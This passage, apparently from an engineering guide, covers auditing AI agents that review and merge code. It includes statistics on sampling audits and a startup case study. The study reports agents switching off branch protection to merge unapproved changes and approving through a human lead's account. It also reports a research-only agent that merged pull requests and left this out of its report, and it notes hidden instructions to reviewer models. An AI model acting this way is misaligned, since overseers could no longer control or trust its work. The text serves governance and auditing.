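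Monperrus discusses several objections himself. He proposes requiring several independent models to agree before approval, and using specialised models for security, to counter blind spots that the writing and reviewing agents share. He concedes that no defence fully stops an attacker from hiding instructions to the reviewer in the code, a danger that doesn't exist with human reviewers.

His weakest answer concerns responsibility. He accepts that automated approval leaves a gap in responsibility when a change causes harm, but holds that ethical questions belong in the planning of the software and in monitoring after release. Monitoring finds an overcharge after customers have paid it, and then someone at the shop has to explain who accepted the change. For each folder where an agent may approve changes, the shop should therefore name the person who granted the permission, answers for what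 merges under it, and can withdraw it. Naming that person isn't enough if a customer requires SLSA's Level 4, because only people count as reviewers under that standard.

### Widen the permission one folder at a time

The shop can begin with the help pages and proceed as follows:

1. **Choose low-risk paths.** A fault there should be cheap, easy to notice and fully reversible. Osmani adds that the automated check must be quick and hard to fake. Even the help pages need an exception for returns and prices, since customers may hold the shop to what it published.
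2. **Run the review agent beside people.** Copilot includes its assessment in every review without counting it, so the shop can compare it with what its own reviewers decide. They should read the change before they read the assessment. The most important cases are those where Copilot called a change ready and a person found a fault. People can also mark Copilot's comments as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", a feature that GitHub added in August, and these labels give a rough count of false alarms.
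3. **Keep every faulty change as a test.** The delivery fix that undercharged island customers can be the first. The shop replays these changes to see whether the review agent still catches them.
4. **Switch on approvals and audit a random sample.** A script should pick the changes after they have merged, because people who choose for themselves tend to pick short or interesting ones. The auditor reviews each as thoroughly as if it were still waiting for approval.
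5. **Write down the stopping rule before starting.** One serious defect might end agent approvals for that folder the same day. The shop also has to define "serious", for instance as anything that charges a wrong amount or exposes customers' data.

### What 300 clean audits support

Suppose that a share p of the changes Copilot approves contain a serious defect. If the shop audits n of them at random, the chance that it finds none is

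(1 − p)^n

With a defect rate of p = 1% and n = 300 audits, the chance that every audit is clean is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A defect rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 clean audits less than one time in twenty. This is what an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence means. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives nearly the same limit.

| Audits with no serious defect | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
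|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If Copilot approves 20 low-risk changes a day and the shop audits five of them for ten minutes each, the audits take 50 minutes a day and reach 300 after 60 working days. The rate of serious defects could still be as high as one in every 100 changes, or one every five working days. The shop may accept that for help pages. With 10 changes a day to payments and personal data, the same rate would mean a serious defect every two weeks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 audits, so the shop would do better to keep its reviewers for payment code.

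The limit applies only to the kind of change in the sample. If 290 of the 300 clean audits were of spelling corrections and 10 were of new pages, those 10 can't rule out a defect rate of 26% in new pages. The limit also holds only if auditors notice every serious defect. If they notice only 60% of them, like the engineer in the earlier example, the limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

The same calculation applies to a perfect score on a test set. A review agent that catches all of 20 known defects may still miss up to 14% of similar ones. The Claude Code team's 100% may be based on far more than 20 cases, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

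### Withdraw it, and start again after a model change

With one serious defect in 300 audits, the upper limit is about 1.6%. The shop should still apply its stopping rule, because a team that starts debating whether 1.6% is acceptable has in effect dropped the rule. A stop doesn't prove that the review agent is bad, since 300 audits would find at least one serious defect about 26% of the time even if only one change in 1,000 had one. Stopping does little harm, because people just go back to reviewing the help pages while someone works out why the agent missed the defect.

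If the shop restarts its count from zero after every defect, even an agent with a 1% defect rate will eventually get 300 clean audits in a row. The shop should keep earlier audits in the total unless it has changed something that could affect the result, such as the agent's instructions, and it should record any such change.

A new model is such a change, whether it reviews the code or writes it, because it may make different mistakes from the old one. The shop should replay its saved faults, run the reviewer alongside people again for a while and begin a new sample. With Copilot, GitHub chooses the mix of models and may alter it, so the shop may not know when its reviewer has changed. Replaying the saved faults every month would reveal at least the larger changes.

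## Check afterwards that the gate held

Auditing a sample of merged changes can show whether the code is sound, but not whether each change went through the merge gate. An administrator may have switched off a rule for ten seconds, or an agent may have approved a change using a person's account. A team can find many such cases by comparing GitHub's records with the rules it meant to enforce. But the records list accounts, revisions and times, so they often don't show whether a person made the decision.

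### A startup that checked its own merges

Manji made this comparison at Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. Its software reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for the fund considering the loan. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit.

Manji is one of three engineers at the company, all of whom use agents. He ran many Claude Code agents at once. One coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals, and the rest mostly wrote code. The agents all worked through his GitHub account, which had administrator rights.

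The study covers the 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents, but only 229 contained a marker such as a line crediting an agent as co-author. He inferred the link for the other 428 because they came from his account, where agents opened nearly everything. Markers undercount agents' work elsewhere too. One of the heaviest Claude Code users at Honeycomb ran 22 sessions in 30 days with no commits marked as AI-written, because that person's tool had the marker switched off.

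To find out who had acted, Manji matched GitHub's records with saved transcripts, which include the commands each agent ran. If an agent ran an approval command just before GitHub recorded an approval, he concluded that the agent had submitted it. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so his transcripts start on 14 September. He also had none from the engineers' computers.

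All of this evidence comes from one small company, and no auditor has tested it. The author directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. The incidents show how a gate can fail, but the rates may differ for other teams.

### Check one merge by hand

Bashi AI's rule was that a change needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the required check. Manji tested whether each merge had both, before the merge and on the exact revision that merged. Anyone with access to the repository can do the same:

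1. Note the author's account, the time of the merge and the head revision (not the new commit that the merge creates on the main branch).
2. List the approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. Count only each reviewer's latest review, and leave out any approval that GitHub or a person dismissed.
3. See whether at least one of these approvals is for the head revision. GitHub stores a commit ID and a time with every review.
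4. List the runs of the required check on the head revision that started before the merge, and take the latest. It must have passed, and it must have finished before the merge.

Here are two invented pull requests from the online shop:

| | Delivery fix | Confirmation email |
|---|---|---|
| Head revision | `a1f3` | `b9d8` |
| Approval from another account | 10:40, for `a1f3` | 11:30, for `b7c2` |
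| Required check on the head revision | Ran 10:03 to 10:13, passed | Ran 11:42 to 11:52, passed |
| Merged | 10:55 | 11:44 |
| Result | Passes | Fails on both conditions |

The delivery fix had an approval and a finished test run for `a1f3` when it merged. For the email, a colleague approved `b7c2`, and the agent then pushed a small correction that became `b9d8`. Nobody approved that version, and its tests were still running when it merged. Someone who opened the pull request the next day would see an approval and a passing check, and might not notice that the approval was for an earlier version and the check had finished after the merge.

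A script can do this for every merge. By default, GitHub returns only the latest attempt of each check, so Manji's script requests every attempt. Otherwise a repeat run could hide an earlier failure.

The check leaves out two of Bashi AI's other rules, that the branch must be up to date with main and that reviewers' comment threads must be closed. It also starts from merged pull requests, so it would miss a commit pushed straight to main. Manji therefore compared main's history with his list of pull requests and found seven direct commits, all from the first two days, when the team was setting up the repository.

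### Results before and after enforcement

The table leaves out 63 merges by a bot that updates outside code, which Manji counted separately.

| Period | Merges | Had both approval and tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 | 26% |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 98% |

During the setup period, administrators could merge without approval. The required test check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no earlier approval from another account, and in 22 more the approval was for an older revision. In the transition period, the team worked under the approval rule, but agents switched off enforcement around some merges.

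Enforcement stayed on from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main branch passed the check, as did three releases. The six failures were among seven merges into working branches, which the gate didn't cover. A single pass rate of 98% would hide this difference, so Manji recommends reporting each branch separately.

The perfect result on main mostly confirms that GitHub's settings worked, because GitHub was enforcing the same two conditions there. Recomputing the result is useful for finding merges that the settings didn't cover. The result doesn't show that the code got better, and two weeks is a short test. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour in the setup period to 21.7 hours afterwards, though other parts of the process changed in the same weeks.

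### Seventy-one merges approved by an agent

Of the 263 merges into main that passed the check, 71 (27%) had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current revision, and approved it. GitHub recorded the approval as coming from Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also had markers showing that an engineer's agent had worked on it. The record for those changes looked as if one person had checked another's work, although one agent had helped write the change and another had approved it.

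Manji had made some of these decisions himself and told an agent to submit them, and had left others to the agent. He didn't record which were which, so he can't say how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept. It might be most of them or very few. This is the study's most important finding, because every merge into main met the rule and still nobody can tell whether a person decided to accept it.

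The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval. Manji's agents had opened the pull requests for 185 of them, which is closer to what a reader of the records would expect. But he couldn't check whether the engineers' agents had submitted any of those approvals, and one engineer said that review agents draft the reviews.

It was also unclear who had decided to merge, as in the public repositories that Chung and Hassan studied. Bashi AI's transcripts do show that an agent gave the command for most merges made from the lead's account, but not on whose instruction.

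Separate accounts for the agents and a code owner rule that counts only people's approvals would have prevented agents from satisfying the approval rule. Manji mentions another project that gave its agent a separate account in October after finding the same problem. Bashi AI planned the same change, but its agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study ended.

### Agents that switched off the gate

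On 25 September, an agent extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent removed it. That agent and its helpers used administrator rights to merge nine pull requests and restored the rule a little over two hours after removing it. None of the ten pull requests that Bashi AI merged that day had an approval.

Later suspensions were much shorter. On 29 September, a script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during an emergency security repair, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement for administrators just before a merge and restored it just afterwards.

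In the transition period, 17 merges into main or production broke the company's rule. People or agents approved 13 of them afterwards, and four were never approved. The approval times showed the problem but not its cause. Without a complete platform log, Manji had to work out the cause from the transcripts and the team's own change log. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch in this period matched a change to the protection settings.

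Agents made every such change in the transcripts, because the account they used to merge code could also edit the rules for merging. Removing the account's administrator rights would have stopped them. A record of the current settings would not have shown the changes, since the settings were back to normal by the time anyone looked.

### A script that misread failed tests

On 1 October, the merge script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had a failed run of the required check before the merge, and the fourth had no run that started in time. After a rerun of a failed job, the script looked only at the overall status of the pull request and took it to mean that everything had passed. It didn't look up how the required check had ended for the exact revision it was merging.

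Enforcement was off because of the emergency repair, so GitHub didn't block the merges. The team's change log, which agents had helped write, also recorded them as passing. The mistake was visible only in the original check runs. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the merged changes may not have caused the failure. Even so, the script labeled them as tested without any basis.

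Branch protection would have prevented these merges. Manji's team also changed the script to read the result of the named check on the exact revision. If the shop's parent process reads test results, it should read them the same way.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

By 14 October, agents had split a redesign of the product's interface into a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one targeted main, and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight in about ten minutes, commenting on each.

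The coordinating agent then merged the upper seven pull requests, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the branch below and so changed its head revision. By the time the agent reached the next pull request, the engineer's approval was for an older version. Six merges went ahead on these outdated approvals, before their tests had run. The tests started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all six passed.

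The agent broke no rule, because Bashi AI had chosen to protect only main and production. When the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files reached the last pull request, the gate worked. GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new version about half an hour later, the tests passed, and the change then entered main.

Even so, an auditor would find it hard to reconstruct what happened, because GitHub lists seven merges by the technical lead within a minute.

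A team that also wants evidence for the intermediate merges has to extend its approval and test rules to the working branches. Otherwise, the final reviewer has to examine the whole combined change, because approvals of the separate parts don't cover how they fit together.

### Conditions and instructions that GitHub did not enforce

On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", that they be fixed so a wrong figure could not pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead account merged both pull requests without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to make one of the corrections.

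The engineer could have prevented this by requesting changes instead of approving. GitHub counts the verdict regardless of the text submitted with it, so a reviewer with a condition should withhold approval until the author has met it.

An earlier incident also involved instructions that no setting enforced. On 19 August, an agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and Manji learned of it from a routine query.

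Bashi AI responded to mistakes like this by writing standing instructions for later agents. Technical controls fully backed 3 of 45 such corrections and partly backed 7. The other 35 worked only if an agent received the text and followed it. The stricter gate now blocks unapproved merges into main, but a research agent with the lead's login could still merge a change that someone else had approved. An account without permission to merge would have prevented the August incident.

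### What the two engineers said about reviewing

Manji couldn't tell from the platform's records how the two engineers review, so he asked them, and they answered separately. When asked whether they read and understand every changed line of agents' work, one chose 3 out of 5 and the other chose 4. The engineer who chose 3 uses review agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post.

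Both engineers thought review was more valuable when they compared a change with something outside the diff than when they only read the diff or confirmed what the automated tests already showed. One ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated run. If the test fails 60% of the time, a single run has a 40% chance of missing the problem. The agent's pull request was fixed before it merged. The other engineer gave the example of boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the code should accept.

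These answers come from two people replying to their own manager, so they don't establish how well review works, but they do support asking reviewers to name something they checked outside the diff. The engineer who relies on review agents may confirm every problem the agents find and still miss the ones the agents overlooked.

The answers also show that a team should define what an approval means. At Bashi AI, it could mean that a person had validated an agent's findings and accepted the change without reading every line. A team may accept that, but it shouldn't tell a customer that an approval means someone read all the code.

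### Keep a record of who decided

The shop can save most of the evidence automatically. For each merge, it should record the target branch, the head revision, the approval and its time, the exact test run, and the account that merged. If an agent or a script did the merge, the record should also include the agent's session or the script's version, and the instruction it followed.

If the parent process writes "approved by the lead engineer" in a merge message, the message is only the parent's claim that she approved the merge. Manji argues that a record counts as independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. The simplest such record is an approval from the lead engineer's own account, if no agent can use her login.

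When a decision comes from a standing rule, such as one that lets Copilot approve corrections to the help pages, the shop should record the rule's version and who adopted it. It should not list a person as the approver of the individual change, because no person approved it.

The shop should also keep a dated list of what the required check contains. On 7 October, Bashi AI split its check, called `test`, into several jobs under the same name, and the next day it added a database security test that ran only after merging. So a pass from September doesn't mean quite the same thing as a pass from October, though they look alike in the history.

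### Run the check every night

Manji needed about a thousand requests to GitHub to check all 786 pull requests. At that rate, checking the shop's 70 merges a day would take about 90 requests, so the shop can easily run the script every night and have an engineer read the failures each morning. Bashi AI had run the check only once, so the study doesn't show how much work running it regularly would save or create.

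GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* explains that the audit log, a list of administrative and other actions, covers the last 180 days, but Git events, such as pushes, are kept for only seven. A team that collects these records only at its yearly audit will find most of the year missing. The nightly script should therefore save its results, and any transcripts the team needs, where agents can't edit or delete them.

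The export also leaves out Git events that began in a web browser or through GitHub's API, so it doesn't contain the Git event for a merge that someone made by clicking the merge button. The script should start from the main branch itself, list every new commit, and match each one to a merged pull request. Any commit without a match needs an explanation.

The audit log records changes to the settings under a category for protected branches. Only an organisation's owners can open the log. Reading it with a script requires GitHub Enterprise Cloud, a more expensive plan, but an owner on another plan can export it by hand. A nightly copy of the settings isn't enough, because it would have missed the ten-second change at Bashi AI.

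Teams that use rulesets can also check GitHub's record of how each rule applied. GitHub (2023) added approvals and test results to that record and let scripts search it. In August, GitHub (2026) released a dashboard that counts passes, failures and bypasses over time, lists the accounts that bypass rules most often, and exports the data. The dashboard is a quick way to find repeated exceptions, but it can't identify an agent using a person's login. It also probably wouldn't catch a merge made while someone had switched the rule off, since there would be no active rule to bypass.

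A team whose agents still share people's accounts can at least give the agents separate access tokens. GitHub lets an organisation's owners search the audit log for everything done with a particular token. The search shows whether an action was done with the agent's token or the person's, but not who decided on it.

If the shop uses a merge queue, the script has to look for the test result on the queue's combined revision as well as on the pull request. Before relying on the script, someone should run it on a few merges with known faults, such as the confirmation email case above, and confirm that it reports them. Once a month, an engineer could also ask the reviewers of five random changes what they checked, since the script can't find that out.

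### Log every emergency exception

A team will sometimes need to merge a repair before the usual review. The SOC 2 guidance allows for this, but it still calls for a process to authorise, design, test, approve and implement urgent changes, a point reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-13 Provides for Changes Necessary in Emergency Situations*. That process may be faster than the usual one.

*Emergency Changes*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, advises companies to define an emergency in advance, so that people can't use the label to avoid ordinary review. It also recommends naming who may approve emergency changes and documenting each one. For the shop, an emergency could mean that customers can't pay, are paying the wrong amount, or risk having their data exposed, but not that a feature is late.

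Suppose the checkout starts rejecting every card at 02:10. An agent writes a repair, and the operations engineer reads it and phones the lead engineer, who agrees to an exception. The log entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Checkout has rejected all cards since 02:10 |
| Authorised by | Lead engineer, by phone at 02:25 |
| Setting changed | Operations engineer let administrators bypass the gate from 02:31 to 02:34 |
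| Merged | Pull request number and exact revision, at 02:33 |
| Tests before the merge | Payment tests passed at 02:29 |
| Tests after the merge | Full suite passed at 02:52 |
| Later review | Lead engineer approved at 09:20 |

The operations engineer lets administrators bypass the gate instead of setting required approvals to zero. If she had set them to zero, the parent process could also have merged unapproved work during those three minutes. She merges the repair herself because no agent has administrator rights.

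Each exception should cover one repair and end as soon as that repair has merged. At Bashi AI, one recorded emergency covered 16 merges that broke the rule, which makes it harder to tell whether each one was urgent. The later review should be recorded with the time it actually happened. An approval at 09:20 can show that someone examined the repair afterwards, but not that anyone approved it before 02:33.

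The shop can then match every suspension in the audit log with an entry in its own log. Datadog's *GitHub a branch protection requirement was overridden by a repository administrator* describes an alert for such events, and its first instruction is to check whether the action was authorised. The team must also check what happened while the gate was open. According to Panther's *GitHub Audit logs queries*, GitHub's log records that someone bypassed branch protection but doesn't explicitly link this to what they did during the bypass. Panther, which sells security monitoring, suggests searching for the same account's other actions around that time.

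### Prepare for the auditor's questions

An auditor looks at more than the merge. *SOC 2 Academy*, from another audit firm, KirkpatrickPrice, lists questions about whether a company authorises changes before making them, documents and tracks them, and tests them before they go live. For the delivery fix, the issue shows who asked for the work, the pull request shows how it changed, and the deployment record shows when customers got it.

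Manji matched likely questions about a change to the records that could answer them. Adapted for the shop, they look like this:

| Question | Record on the platform | What the shop should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | Account, revision and time of the review | Proof that agents can't use that account |
| Was that the version that merged? | Revision in the review and head revision | Approval of the final combination, if the work came from several branches |
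| Did the tests pass first? | Start, end and result of the required check | What the check contained at the time |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Audit log and branch history | The exception log and nightly results |
| Who merged it? | Account and time | The script or agent, and the instruction it followed |

An auditor will probably choose examples from the changes that reached production, which by the end of the study included 43 of Bashi AI's 71 agent-approved merges. Manji expects an auditor to read these merges as his own approvals unless the company explains otherwise. He plans to disclose them in the system description that accompanies the audit.

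Disclosure is better than leaving the auditor with the wrong impression, but it can't recover the missing decisions. The auditor might accept other evidence for those changes or report that the control didn't work as described. The shop can avoid the problem by telling its auditor early how agents, people and scripts divide the work, and asking what evidence would be enough.

If a team tests after merging, as @IT reports that Anthropic does, the nightly check has to cover deployments as well as merges.

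### Decide whether to revert

Manji gives no rule for when to revert a merge that fails the check. Missing evidence doesn't mean the code is wrong. If 4 in every 100 changes contained a defect, as in the earlier example, reverting 71 changes would remove about 3 defects and 68 sound changes. Reviewing all 71 for 15 minutes each would take just under 18 hours, and an engineer who caught 60% of the defects would find about 2. So a late review is the better response for most changes.

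The shop should decide according to what the code could do before someone has reviewed it:

- If the change is harming customers, the shop reverts it or switches off its feature flag immediately, even if its approval and tests are in order.
- If nobody can explain how the change got in, the shop first blocks the account that merged it. It then reverts the change and looks for others from the same account.
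- If the change affects payments or personal data, a qualified engineer reviews it the same day. If nobody is available, the shop reverts it.
- For other changes, the shop runs the missing tests straight away and has a person review the code within one working day. If both go well, the change stays, with a note that the evidence came late.

Before reverting a merged change, an engineer should check whether it has altered stored data and whether later changes depend on it, as the invoice depends on the new delivery calculation. If either is true, a new correction may be safer than a revert. Both change the main branch, so whichever is used needs its own approval and tests, or an entry in the exception log if it can't wait.
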